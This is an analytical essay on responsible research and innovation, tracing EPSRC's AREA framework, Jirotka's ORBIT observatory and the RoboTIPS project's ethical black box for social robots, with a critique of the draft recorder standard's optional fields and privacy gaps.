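# Responsible research and innovation as the framework of Oxford's RoboTIPS project

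## What responsible research and innovation is, and what RoboTIPS promised to do with it

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a way of steering research towards results that society wants. Researchers who follow it consider the consequences of their work early enough to change course, and involve the people it will affect. The European Commission and the UK's main public funder of engineering research both adopted it in the early 2010s, sometimes under the shorter name "responsible innovation". RoboTIPS, a fellowship project that Marina Jirotka led at the University of Oxford with Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England, set out to apply RRI to robots that work among people, and especially to investigating accidents involving them.

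The case for RRI starts from a gap in ethics review. Before a study begins, an ethics committee checks that the participants have consented, that the study will not harm them and that the researchers will keep personal data safe. It seldom asks how the finished technology will affect society. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, a 2017 paper by Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues on information and communications technology (ICT), gives the example of software that allocates, assesses and rewards work. A trial of such software could treat every volunteer impeccably and still leave open whose interests the software serves. The paper notes that such problems often come to light only after a technology has become part of ordinary life. Computing already had professional codes, a scholarly field of computer ethics and a tradition of designing systems with their users. In their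 view, it lacked a way to combine these so that researchers, funders, companies and citizens could discuss the goals of research together.

### From nanotechnology to the AREA framework

RRI developed outside computing. European governments entered the 2000s damaged by "mad cow disease" and the public fight over genetically modified crops. *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) describes a wish not to repeat the crops controversy, in which industry and governments had set the research agenda without involving the rest of society enough. Nanotechnology was the next field with great economic promise and equally great uncertainty, so the Commission paid for projects that brought scientists and the public together while the research was still young. All three authors helped to create RRI, so this is an insiders' history, though a frank one. They recall that in May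 2011 the Commission invited academics and policy officials to a two-day workshop on RRI in Brussels. Few of those invited had heard of RRI, and the official who opened the workshop asked them to help define it.

Synthetic biology and geoengineering came next. In Britain the central body was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the country's largest public funder in those sciences. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2020), a study of the council over ten years, found that SPICE, a 2011 climate-engineering project, and public concern about synthetic biology both led EPSRC to doubt that its existing rules on responsible conduct were enough. EPSRC worked with academics on a remedy, and in 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework with four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking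 ahead about what an innovation might bring. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means deliberating with the public and with stakeholders, who include anyone who makes, uses, regulates or is affected by a technology. Responsiveness means changing the aims and course of the work in light of the other three.

EPSRC wrote the framework into its policy the same year and restated the dimensions as the verbs anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA). The definitions below follow EPSRC, and the examples involve an imaginary team building a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine.

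- To anticipate is to describe and analyse the impacts, intended or otherwise, that might arise. EPSRC tells researchers not to predict. They should explore economic, social and environmental effects that would otherwise get little discussion. The team might ask whether relatives will visit less often once the robot has moved in.
- To reflect is to examine the purposes of the research, the motives behind it and its possible implications, together with the uncertainties, areas of ignorance, assumptions and dilemmas that come with them. The team might notice that it has blamed missed pills on forgetfulness, when some people skip them because of side effects.
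- To engage is to open these visions, impacts and questions to wider deliberation and debate, in an inclusive way. The team might invite care-home residents, nurses and families to discuss the robot before it settles what the robot will do.
- To act is to use the other three activities to influence the direction of the research itself. If residents object to a camera in the bedroom, the team finds a design that works without one.

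Acting is the most important part of AREA, because a team can hold workshops and write thoughtful reports and still build exactly what it had planned. The fairest test of a project that claims to follow AREA is therefore whether doing so changed any of its decisions.

The European Union defined RRI differently. The Rome Declaration of 2014, issued at a Commission-sponsored conference, opened with a broad call to align research with the values, needs and expectations of society. A footnote listed six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access and governance. The selection puzzled academics. According to Owen and colleagues, the keys were chosen for administrative reasons, because they matched work that the Commission's science-and-society programme already did and let the programme and its staff continue. Governance was soon dropped from the list because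 officials found it too hard to implement.

The keys are topics, whereas AREA is a way of working. The imaginary robot team could make its papers free to read, hire as many women as men and give talks in schools without ever asking whether the robot is a good idea. It could also follow AREA faithfully and publish behind a paywall. Officials could measure the keys, which was an advantage, and gender inequality in science deserves attention whatever one thinks of RRI. But Owen and his co-authors regret that the more ambitious aim of changing how societies choose and direct their innovations was lost. RoboTIPS, which EPSRC funded, belongs to the British tradition.

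### Objections, and how far the framework has spread

Jirotka and her co-authors acknowledge several problems with RRI. Research and innovation do not follow a straight, predictable path from idea to product, so their consequences are hard to foresee. Treating the two as one activity also hides differences between them. Plural democracies usually have no settled agreement on what is acceptable or desirable. Organisations can misuse stakeholder engagement for their own ends. RRI also reflects particular values, so trying to introduce it may set off power struggles.

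Jirotka and colleagues reply that RRI links existing practices, such as research ethics, professional codes and participatory design (in which future users help to design a system), and tries to widen their reach, rather than imposing a new system of control from above. That answers the fear of extra bureaucracy reasonably well. It does much less about disagreement over values, because linking existing practices does not settle whose view should prevail. Here they set a more modest aim, writing that RRI cannot fix a general definition of what counts as responsible and should instead make people alert to the issues and willing to respond to one another's needs. Conflicts of interest will remain, though the parties may come to understand them better.

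Blok and Lemmens (2015), two philosophers in the Netherlands, give a harsher assessment in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*. They doubt that companies can be as open as the theory requires. A firm often profits because it knows something that its competitors and customers do not, and full transparency would mean giving up that advantage. They also doubt that consultation leads to better outcomes. Many stakeholders took part in the development of biofuels, which looked renewable, local and clean. Farmers then switched land to fuel crops, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. The example illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology-policy analyst David Collingridge: nobody knows a technology's effects while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, it is too entrenched to change easily.

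The dilemma is a serious difficulty, but more for prediction than for AREA, since EPSRC asks researchers to explore possibilities and keep adjusting. The biofuels case may also be as much an objection to narrow consultation as to consultation itself, if the people who ended up paying more for food were not consulted. Blok and Lemmens also raise the lack of shared goals, but Owen and colleagues suggest in their 2021 retrospective that RRI need not always seek consensus and could serve as a place for open dispute. The objection about commercial secrecy is harder to answer, and it matters a good deal for RoboTIPS because an accident recorder is useful only if someone outside the manufacturer can read it.

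A further doubt concerns computing. In *Broadening our horizons*, Bryce, Leach and colleagues (2022) examined the founding accounts of RRI and the works behind them to see which technologies their authors had in mind. They found digital examples, some of them brief, and took this as modest support for applying RRI to digital technology, but they called for more thought about software that many people develop and that others recombine into new products. This is friendly criticism, since Bernd Stahl, one of the paper's authors, had also written the 2017 paper with Jirotka that proposed AREA Plus, a version of the framework for ICT.

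Researchers appear to have taken little notice of AREA. Owen and colleagues searched 299 EPSRC funding calls from 2013 to 2017 and found that 58 (19 per cent) referred to RRI, but only two explicitly tied it to the evaluation of proposals. The proportion of applications that mentioned RRI stayed below 1.5 per cent in every year. Owen and colleagues also counted eight mentions between 2009 and 2017 in ordinary grant proposals, where researchers choose their own subject. In 2016, about 91 per cent of the council's doctoral training centres reported ethics activities, but just 3.5 per cent reported RRI training along AREA lines.

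Keyword counts can miss good practice that goes by another name, and they can overrate proposals that use the phrase but do nothing about it. But the interviews were consistent with the counts. Academics told the researchers that RRI brought no career reward, that peer reviewers looked at technical excellence, and that colleagues tended to reduce RRI to things they already did, such as laboratory safety or public outreach.

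In 2018, EPSRC began to require AREA training for every student in its new doctoral centres. The framework is still in force. EPSRC's page on it, last updated on 20 January 2026, retains the four activities and recommends that all its researchers show awareness of RRI and commitment to it. EPSRC still does not prescribe how, noting that detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted in some areas and required in others. UKRI, the umbrella body for the UK's research councils, includes AREA in the guidance on its *Responsible innovation* page, and in January 2025 the UK Research Integrity Office, UKRIO (2025), presented it to researchers as a key UK framework. AREA is therefore well established in policy and guidance, but its effect on what engineers build is much less certain. According to *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, the report of a pilot project with EPSRC-funded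 researchers and doctoral students, there has been little empirical work on whether such training changes design practices.

### What RoboTIPS set out to do

RoboTIPS began in March 2019, at about the time EPSRC was funding the first doctoral centres under the stricter rule, and was due to end in February 2024. Its full title is "RoboTIPS: Developing Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy". EPSRC funded it through an Established Career Digital Economy Fellowship (EP/S005099/1), a personal award to Jirotka. Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was co-investigator. The team also included Helena Webb, who worked with Jirotka in Oxford's human-centred computing group.

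The project dealt with social robots, a term its members use more broadly than most roboticists do. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any robot that works in human surroundings and deals directly with people, including driverless cars, care robots and robot toys. These robots have no safety cage around them, and many of their users are children or frail people without training. Winfield and colleagues regard accidents as inevitable, and point out that if a care robot today failed to raise the alarm after someone fell, the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why.

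The project's answer was the ethical black box, a robot's counterpart to an aircraft's flight data recorder. It continuously logs what a robot senses and does, along with the relevant parts of its internal state, and designers can extend it to cover the robot's software decisions. Investigators could use the log, with other evidence, to work out what happened and recommend changes.

Winfield and colleagues place this work within responsible robotics, which they define as applying RRI to the design, manufacture, operation, repair and end-of-life recycling of robots, in a way that seeks "the most benefit to society and the least harm to the environment". This definition covers much more than research. EPSRC can set expectations for the researchers it funds, but not for the company that repairs a robot or the care home that runs one, so responsible robotics in this sense also needs standards,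 regulators and willing firms.

The main challenge, as the University of Oxford's *RoboTIPS* page puts it, was to embed RRI in the practices of technology developers and to create positive examples of it in action. Over five years the team promised to develop:

1. a grounded approach to RRI for technology in the digital economy;
2. practical methods with which developers of autonomous systems can design accountable technologies;
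3. new modes of accountability, and new concepts of liability, to suit groups in which humans and robots act together;
4. a first concrete example of a digital-economy technology that its makers had developed through RRI.

The RoboTIPS team said on the project's website that it planned to involve a wide variety of stakeholders, fit the black box to several social robots in different settings, and stage mock investigations of simulated accidents. It also planned to compare its approach with related ones such as value-sensitive design, explore new forms of governance, and publish a "Responsibility Toolkit" for developers and policymakers.

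A research team could keep some of these promises more fully than others by its own efforts. It can write methods and build a recorder, but new concepts of liability have little effect unless courts, insurers or legislators adopt them. Jirotka and Winfield had also been working on the concrete example, the ethical black box, for some time before the fellowship began, and they came to the project already convinced that robots should carry one. That left little room for RRI to affect whether a recorder was built at all, so its influence has to show in narrower choices, such as what the recorder stores, who may read it and how investigators use it.

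## Jirotka's earlier work on responsible computing and the ORBIT observatory

Before RoboTIPS, Jirotka spent years asking how computing researchers could practise RRI. From 2011 she led the Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (FRRIICT), an EPSRC-funded project, with Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University as co-investigator. The team wanted to write guidance that people in computing would use, so they first asked them what they thought they were responsible for.

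### What computing researchers said about responsibility

Eden, Jirotka and Stahl (2013), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, report on 67 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Forty-eight were with British academics in computer science and related fields, from doctoral students to professors. Eleven were with staff of funding bodies, three with companies, three with professional organisations and two with NGOs. The team chose to cover many branches of computing rather than a few in depth, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Because only three interviews were with companies, the study is much better evidence about universities than about software firms.

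Many of the academics believed that they and their colleagues were already responsible, meaning that their experiments were reproducible, their laboratories safe, their data secure and their participants informed. Universities already check roughly these things. Beyond these, many struggled to name any harm their research might do. They had little practice, since grant applicants had to describe the benefits of their work but not its risks. Some feared that mentioning risks in a proposal would lose them the grant. Late in the interview, some who had resisted the subject conceded that nobody had asked them such questions before.

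Their ethical worries included surveillance, military work and software that replaces workers. Roboticists described an argument in their field over whether patients should be able to switch off a robot that assists them.

How much responsibility researchers accepted depended largely on whether they called their work fundamental or applied. One postdoctoral roboticist had helped build a robot that could throw a ball six metres, where earlier versions managed one. He saw performance as his job and told the interviewers, "How you use that performance is not our part I think." A professor of human-robot interaction, by contrast, studied how a household robot should approach people and hand them things, and whether they would accept it, but still thought it impossible to foresee every bad consequence. Eden and colleagues saw this division as a problem because, if only applied researchers think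 about society, they must design around technologies whose critical features others have already settled.

### From four concerns to sixteen cells

In their 2017 article, Jirotka and colleagues used the study to explain why computing needed its own version of AREA. They set out four concerns, each labelled with a word beginning with P.

- Product: the uses of ICT are hard to predict. Computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can adapt them to almost any task that consists of inputs, logical operations and outputs. Companies and users therefore take research in directions its authors never considered.
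- Process: software moves fast. A developer can write a program, release it and see it spread widely on the same day, with little or no oversight.
- People: many hands share the work. When dozens of programmers have contributed to a system, and especially when some of them belong to an open-source project outside the organisation, it is difficult to hold any one of them accountable for what it does.
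- Purpose: pervasive technologies run into one another. As the boundaries between systems blur, so does the answer to what a given piece of research is for.

The article presents these as concerns that came up in the interviews (it gives their number as five but lists four). The 2013 paper only partly supports this. The difficulty of prediction is prominent among its interview findings, but malleability, many hands and the merging of technologies all appear in its review of earlier literature. Those findings were preliminary, so the later article may draw on interviews that the 2013 paper left out. More probably, the four Ps combine what researchers said with what computer ethicists had already written. This does not make the concerns wrong, and one professor of microelectronics gave an example of many hands, explaining that he specified what he wanted on a chip and the manufacturers were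 responsible for how they put it there.

AREA Plus combines the four Ps with the four AREA activities in a grid of sixteen cells, each with its own questions. The most complete short version is a sheet called *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*, from ORBIT, the observatory that grew out of FRRIICT. The table compares the sheet's headings with the 2017 article and adds the sheet's questions for the "anticipate" row.

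| | Concern in Jirotka and colleagues | Concern on the sheet from ORBIT | Questions under "anticipate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Speed of development and release | Speed of innovation and diffusion | Is the planned research methodology acceptable? |
| Product | Unpredictable uses, malleability | Ubiquity and pervasiveness; applied and fundamental research | Will the products be socially desirable? How sustainable are the outcomes? |
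| Purpose | Pervasiveness and blurred boundaries | Logical malleability | Why should this research be undertaken? |
| People | Many hands | Many hands | Have we included the right stakeholders? |

Malleability and pervasiveness have changed places. ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course Participant handbook* has the same headings, so this was not a slip on a single sheet. Either arrangement is defensible, because malleability makes a product's effects hard to foresee and also means that a program has no fixed purpose. Anyone using the grid can ignore the difference, since the questions in each cell follow from the P, not the concern printed beside it. But if two of the four concerns can trade places without altering a question, the concerns are better read as background to the grid than as its foundation.

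Under "process" in the "anticipate" row, the sheet lists laboratory safety, ethical approval, informed consent, risk assessment and a data management plan. The imaginary team with the medicine-reminder robot would have to decide, for instance, how to obtain consent from a resident with dementia. This cell adds the least, because the interviewees already regarded most of it as their job.

Under product, the sheet recommends foresight exercises and scenarios, so the team might write one in which a care home buys the robot and then cuts its night staff. The question on sustainability covers materials and energy, including what happens to old batteries. Under purpose, the sheet lists social need, economic growth and scientific curiosity as possible reasons for doing research, without ranking them. This part is more uncomfortable because the team must decide whether residents want reminders or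 managers want a smaller wage bill. Under people, the team might find that it has invited nurses and families to its meetings but no residents.

The rest of the grid is uneven. The "reflect" questions about people are some of the best on the sheet, including who benefits, who is in control and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. The "engage" row is thin. The only method it suggests under purpose and people is "public engagement mechanisms", which is little help to an engineer who has never run a public meeting.

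### Why the framework consists of questions

Jirotka and colleagues rejected a list of approved features because people disagree about what is acceptable and the answer changes with the setting. They wanted to open up discussion among experts but accepted that designers must eventually close it by choosing one design. They also expected users to challenge and adapt the framework itself. As a precedent, they cite RRI indicators that Strand and colleagues drew up for the European Commission, with the warning that each field would need to rework them.

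Questions also suited the people FRRIICT had interviewed, because a researcher who thinks prediction impossible can still discuss what might happen. Jirotka and colleagues add that computing has produced visions of the future for decades, mostly without examining them, so anticipation is less foreign to the field than some interviewees supposed. Eden and colleagues had earlier suggested presenting RRI as a "problem space" instead of a matter of responsibility, which makes it resemble ordinary engineering and sound less like an accusation. Engineers who design for privacy, for example, already imagine how someone could misuse a system and then look for a remedy, such as collecting less data.

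The drawback of ORBIT's open questions is that a reviewer who finds a team's answers weak has no agreed standard by which to object. "Can the patient switch the robot off?" is cruder than any question on ORBIT's sheet, but it can be answered yes or no. Open questions work better early in a project, when nobody yet knows what the requirements should be. By the time a robot is about to enter a care home, some of the answers should have become requirements.

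### ORBIT, from research project to training company

FRRIICT's original aims, set out in Horizon's *Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT*, included a self-sustaining "ICT Observatory" to serve as a community portal. In *The observatory for responsible research and innovation in ICT*, Eden, Stahl and colleagues (2015) describe building and testing this resource as a place to exchange knowledge and good practice.

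ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, took over that role in January 2017 as a five-year EPSRC project led by Jirotka and Stahl. It launched publicly at the House of Lords on 30 January 2018. In *Building a better IT future*, an article from that summer, ORBIT's project officer, Nulli, lists ORBIT's services as training, help with research proposals, case studies, a self-assessment tool and a new open-access journal. ORBIT is now an academic partner of Elsevier's *Journal of Responsible Technology*, and its current account of its work does not mention the journal it launched.

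In 2020 the project set up a not-for-profit company, ORBIT-RRI Ltd, which continued after the grant ended in early 2022. Its five members are the two universities and three directors. It puts any surplus from training and consultancy into its free materials. Jirotka and Stahl are still listed as co-investigators.

Training is ORBIT's main activity in 2026. According to ORBIT's *Responsible Research and Innovation training, built for you*, it runs workshops for universities and doctoral centres, ideally for groups of 15 to 40. These range from a single day to a series spread over a whole doctoral programme. ORBIT doesn't sell individual places, because facilitators build each course around the participants' projects. Anyone can take three half-hour introductory courses or use three diagnostic tools for free. ORBIT has also begun to offer training to companies, citing their duty under the EU's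 AI Act to ensure that staff understand AI.

One of the free tools estimates how much RRI a project needs, which the grid does not. According to the handbook, users first rate their technology on a nine-step readiness scale that NASA devised. They then count how many of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals it affects and say whether they have quantified the effect. A table converts the answers into a level of RRI from 1 to 5. A robot at readiness level 4 that affects two goals would need level 3 if its makers had measured the effects, and level 5 if they had not. Giving uncertainty this much weight is sensible, but the goals are a rough measure of social impact and might barely reflect a robot's invasion of its owner's privacy.

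In its entry on the article by Jirotka and colleagues for the UK's 2021 research assessment, De Montfort put the ORBIT project at £450,000 and reported training for about 1,000 PhD students in 22 doctoral centres. In an undated profile on the course website Udemy, ORBIT claims more than 6,000 researchers at 32 institutions. Both organisations have an interest in these figures, which don't show whether anyone worked differently afterwards. No independent evaluation of ORBIT's courses or tools appears to have been published.

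ORBIT's *RRI Maturity, and how to move up the levels* puts most British research institutions between the second and third of five maturity levels, but gives no data to support this. At the second level, an institution has scattered RRI activities that rarely change its research.

### Does self-assessment become box-ticking?

ORBIT's self-assessment tool is an online form with sixty statements, six under each of ten headings. Users rate each statement on a five-step scale and, according to the handbook, receive a radar graph of the results. A typical statement is that the project has ways to think about possible abuses of its work. The answers range from "unaware" at the lowest, meaning that the user does not know how the organisation deals with the matter, to "strategic" at the highest, meaning that it is "mandated by my organisation for all projects".

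This scale measures the wrong thing, because a team that thought hard about misuse on its own initiative could score poorly, while one that filled in a compulsory form without thinking would get top marks. Anticipation, reflection and engagement each have a heading, as do topics such as open science and environmental sustainability, but "act" does not. Acting matters most, yet the closest match is one statement in sixty, listed under governance, that likely outcomes will change the course of the research. This version requires users to register, whereas ORBIT's current tools need no account, so the wording may have changed.

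ORBIT's *RRI Maturity* describes RRI as continual learning rather than a checklist, and the training page promises "a working habit, not a compliance exercise". The handbook calls the radar graph a snapshot and follows it with questions about what to improve and how. *Project RRI Intensity Level*, ORBIT's current page for the tool that sets the level, has users combine the tool's result with their self-assessment to generate an action plan. ORBIT stores none of the answers. That privacy is probably the best safeguard against box-ticking, since people have little reason to flatter themselves on a form that nobody else will read.

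In its commercial pitch, however, ORBIT also tells the directors of doctoral centres that its courses will give them something concrete to report to EPSRC. There is nothing improper in that, but a director who buys training for that reason wants evidence of compliance, whatever the trainers want. ORBIT's answer therefore works better for its workshops, where colleagues can question one another about real projects, than for a form that gives teams credit for having a rule. A better form would ask teams to describe one decision they had changed and explain why.

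### What passed to RoboTIPS

Jirotka led FRRIICT, co-led ORBIT and then led RoboTIPS, all funded by EPSRC. The ORBIT grant overlapped with RoboTIPS for nearly three years. The stated aims of the earlier work and RoboTIPS also fit together. In 2017 Jirotka and colleagues wrote that RRI in computing would probably need more detailed case studies than their article could provide. Two years later RoboTIPS promised a first concrete example of a digital-economy technology developed through RRI.

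Other connections are plausible but inferred. Robots had served as examples throughout. Cyber Security Oxford's *Responsible Innovation in ICT* presents a short FRRIICT film about a robot that responds to emotion, and in 2018 Nulli used a similar robot to ask who would have access to the data it stored about its owner. The same question arises for any accident recorder. The sheet's question about who will take responsibility if things go wrong comes close to summarising RoboTIPS. That similarity does not show that the grid prompted the project's interest in the question, and RoboTIPS's four promises did not include working through the sixteen cells.

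RoboTIPS departed from the earlier work on one point. Jirotka and colleagues had described responsible behaviour as "less about accountability and liability, and more about care and responsiveness", but RoboTIPS set out to develop new modes of accountability and new concepts of liability. Accidents probably explain the change. A research team can treat responsibility as shared among many people before anything has gone wrong, but once a robot has injured someone, the family will want to know which of those people made the mistake.

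## How the framework was applied to the robot recorder

RoboTIPS developed the ethical black box to help answer that family's question, but the idea was older than the project. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry such a recorder, and argued that the public was unlikely to trust them without one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft technical standard for the device in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The team explains some of the connections between AREA and the design in its papers, but readers have to infer the rest.

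### Anticipate: from robot accidents to aviation

The team is most explicit about anticipation. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues (2019), in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, write that it led them to consider the harm social robots might do and the loss of public trust that would follow. It also led them to look to a more trusted industry, aviation. An aircraft has one recorder that samples flight data several times a second and another that records cockpit sounds. After an accident, investigators combine the recordings with testimony and expert knowledge, and the whole industry can learn from their findings. Webb and colleagues did not assume that every detail would transfer to robots.

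They cite the 2017 proposal, *The case for an ethical black box*, for this process of anticipation and describe no separate exercise. A robotics conference accepted that paper in March 2017, two years before RoboTIPS began, so the thinking they credit to the project had already taken place by then. It looks more like the reasoning of two experts than the scenario-writing that ORBIT recommends.

The project later tried a more methodical technique called ethical risk assessment. As in an ordinary risk assessment, designers list the hazards, judge how likely and serious the harm is, and decide what to do about each one, but they consider a wider class of harms. BS 8611, a British standard from 2016, counts damage to people's mental well-being, to society or to the environment as ethical harm, and lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy.

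Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, place the technique within RRI, naming AREA as a suitable framework, and apply it to an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings and responds to hugs. It also lets parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. Winfield and Winkle find 13 hazards and rate four of them high:

- Parents might come to rely on the child-minding function, so the designers should remove it.
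- A child might not know whether her parents are listening, so the bear should announce when they are and use their voice instead of its own.
- Hackers might take control of the bear, so it needs strong encryption and passwords.
- Without a log, nobody could properly investigate an accident, so the bear needs an ethical black box.

Among the medium risks is obsessive play, for which they suggest that the bear should sometimes announce that it needs to sleep.

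The technique fits AREA because it turns worries into design changes. The bear was fictional, however, so nobody lost anything by removing a feature that parents might have paid for. The fourth recommendation also gives the recorder little independent support, because Winfield had advocated recorders for years, and he and Winkle themselves added the lack of a log to the hazards in BS 8611. They admit that such assessments are subjective and advise design teams to consult a diverse group of potential users.

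### Reflect: why principles were not enough

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven published in 2017 alone, but found little evidence that organisations had put any into effect. "Principles are not practice", they wrote, and proposed that organisations adopt a code of conduct, train all their staff in ethics and RRI, practise RRI (for instance through AREA), publish evidence of how they do so, and sincerely value this work. They also distinguished transparency about how people develop a robot from transparency about what the robot does. The recorder provides the second kind, especially for accident investigators.

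Webb and colleagues developed the argument by drawing on the work of Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* examined how people used an "intelligent" machine. Suchman argued that people use a plan as one resource among others and interpret it to suit their circumstances, so the plan does not produce their actions. A care home might require its robot to stay a metre away from residents, but that rule does not determine what happens when a resident grabs the robot's arm. On this view, safety depends on how the person and the robot respond to each other, so researchers have to study it in realistic settings.

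Webb and colleagues expected two trials with identical scripts to produce different logs. They also said a robot's log would not be neutral, so investigators would have to weigh it against witnesses' accounts. Both points support their decision to test the recorder in staged accidents.

Webb and colleagues contrast broad guidelines with flexible mechanisms such as the recorder. But manufacturers would still need a technical standard that sets out in advance what to log, and people would interpret that standard just as they interpret guidelines.

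The team also reflected mostly on other people's principles, whereas AREA asks researchers to question their own assumptions. The team's largest assumption is that social robots should have a recorder. In the draft standard, Winfield and colleagues explain that they call the recorder "ethical" to stress that using social robots without one would be irresponsible. That makes it awkward for the team to ask whether some robots would be better without one.

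### Engage: what the team planned and what it reported

Webb and colleagues promised to involve outsiders throughout the project. Jirotka similarly wrote in *Responsible Robotics*, a post for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), that the team would develop the recorder's requirements with designers and partners. The table compares these plans with what the project later reported about the design of the recorder.

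| Planned | Reported |
|---|---|
| Ethnographic studies of people who design and develop social robots | Fieldwork with robotics professionals and others |
| Requirements developed jointly with designers and partners | A design session among the project's own researchers |
| Workshops, roundtables, surveys and focus groups with regulators, policymakers, users and others | Two roundtables with a parliamentary group |
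| Speculative design exercises, imagining new institutions and technologies, near the end | None named in the project's publications or closing programme |

The fieldwork is the most important example of how the framework was applied. According to the RoboTIPS team page, Helena Webb carried it out to elicit the recorder's requirements, so some engagement with developers did take place. But the evidence for this is one sentence in a staff biography. The project's publication list, which runs to 2025, has no paper devoted to the fieldwork, and neither the number of participants nor the requirements they gave appear to be public. Winfield and Jirotka wrote in 2018 that an organisation must show how it is ethical, ideally through case studies. By that standard, the lack of a published account is a serious omission.

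More is known about the design session, which *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes. Researchers in human-robot interaction, human-centred computing and experimental psychology met in a mock-up flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. They discussed which data investigators would need and where a care robot ends and the smart home around it begins. They concluded that exchanges between robot and user would probably be crucial to an investigation, but left open how much of them to log. These questions were sensible, but all the participants were members of the project.

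The roundtables came late. Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute reports that on 9 February 2022 the team presented an open standard to robotics experts and policymakers for feedback. According to Policy Connect, a cross-party policy organisation, the discussion covered transparency, the policy road map and what government should do first. Its account of this policy discussion includes no request to change the recorder. Policy Connect announced a second roundtable, on the new draft, for 14 April, and the team published the draft in May.

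The pandemic explains some of the shortfall. Winfield recalls in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025), a page on his blog, that it closed the laboratory just as the team was ready to try its first staged accident. But some fieldwork did go ahead, and the pandemic does not explain why it remained unpublished.

### Act: what the draft standard records

Winfield began writing the software himself in early 2021. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he describes a first version for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. This recorder logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a code for what the robot was doing. Data flowed only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder could not interfere with the robot. The team also built a recorder for the MIRO robot before drafting the standard, according to Winfield's *A draft open standard for an Ethical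 Black Box* (Robohub, 2022).

The draft, numbered 0.1, specifies a log in plain text with three types of record:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot and its manufacturer, and names a responsible person with contact details.
- One "data data" record gives the number of log entries and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records hold the log itself. Each has a date, a time, a series of labelled fields and a checksum, which is a short code that reveals whether the record has become corrupted. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

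In the draft's example, a wheeled robot logs the angle of each wheel, its infrared readings and decision code 0020, with the reason "obstacle detected". Other fields can hold pictures, sound clips, the user's commands and the robot's replies. The draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, pictures every ten seconds or less often, and commands as they occur. Two seconds suits a slow indoor robot, but a driverless car, which RoboTIPS also counts as a social robot, travels about 27 metres in that time at 30 miles an hour. Manufacturers could choose a shorter interval. In 2018, Winfield and Jirotka had expected different kinds of robot to need different standards.

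A bigger weakness is that the draft requires manufacturers to log very little. Winfield and colleagues write that the recorder needs data on the robot's sensors, movements and decisions, but they make all those fields optional. Apart from administrative items, the only compulsory entry in a robot data record is the time on the robot's own clock. The draft could have required each field for any robot that has the relevant part, so that only robots without cameras, for example, could omit pictures. Manufacturers or operators also choose their own decision codes and need not give reasons. An outside investigator who found "0020" in a log might have to ask the manufacturer what it meant, even though the recorder was supposed to end this dependence on goodwill.

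Winfield and colleagues credit none of these choices to interviews or workshops. Many came from Winfield's code, which already had the one-way flow of data and the fields for motors, infrared sensors, battery and decisions. The fields for commands, replies, sound and pictures fit the interest in exchanges between robot and user at the design session, and the requirement to name a responsible person fits ORBIT's question about who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Both links are plausible, but the team does not state them. There is also some evidence against the session's influence. People at the design session expected to log data from the smart home, but the draft has no separate field for it, while it does have one for line-following sensors, which are typical of small teaching robots.

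In 2019 Webb and colleagues wanted the recorder to include a system that would let people ask the robot why it had just done something. The draft still lists such explanations as a benefit, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the robot would have to read its own recorder to give them, which would break the engineering rule that data must flow only one way.

### Accountability against privacy in the home

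In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (2019), Winfield imagines a grandmother who lives alone with a care robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. Doctors later find bruises on her legs that match the robot. To learn whether it knocked her over, investigators would want to know what its camera captured, what she said to it and where she was. Winkle and colleagues expected the recorder to log much of this, including video and voice. In a 2022 article on The Next Web, a project member wrote that the team builds the recorder to store everything a robot acts on, which could include brainwave activity.

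On an ordinary day the same log would record the grandmother's conversations, her visitors and the time she got out of bed. A care company might use it to check on its cleaners, or relatives might use it to settle a quarrel. The comparison with aviation is weakest here, because the robot would record the grandmother in her own home, whereas a cockpit recorder only records pilots at work.

Winfield and colleagues do not mention privacy in the draft. Recording pictures and sound is optional. New records eventually overwrite old ones, but the draft sets no limit on how long data may be kept. That depends on the size of the memory, which is cheap. At the image size and frequency in the draft's example, a 64-gigabyte card would hold well over a week of pictures. The draft has no rules on who may read the log and does not require encryption. Its checksum catches accidental damage but offers little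 protection against tampering, since anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. Winfield and colleagues also recommend that designers and operators use the recorder's data to fix and improve robots, which gives companies a reason to read the logs even when nobody has been hurt.

The team already knew about the problem. In the teddy-bear study, Winfield and Winkle called for both the immediate deletion of personal data and a data logger. They partly reconciled the two by applying the deletion rule to data sent to the cloud and having the recorder keep only the last few hours of data, inside the bear. The draft includes neither limit. When Winfield published the draft, he called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format. He promised further versions, but the project's publication list contains none.

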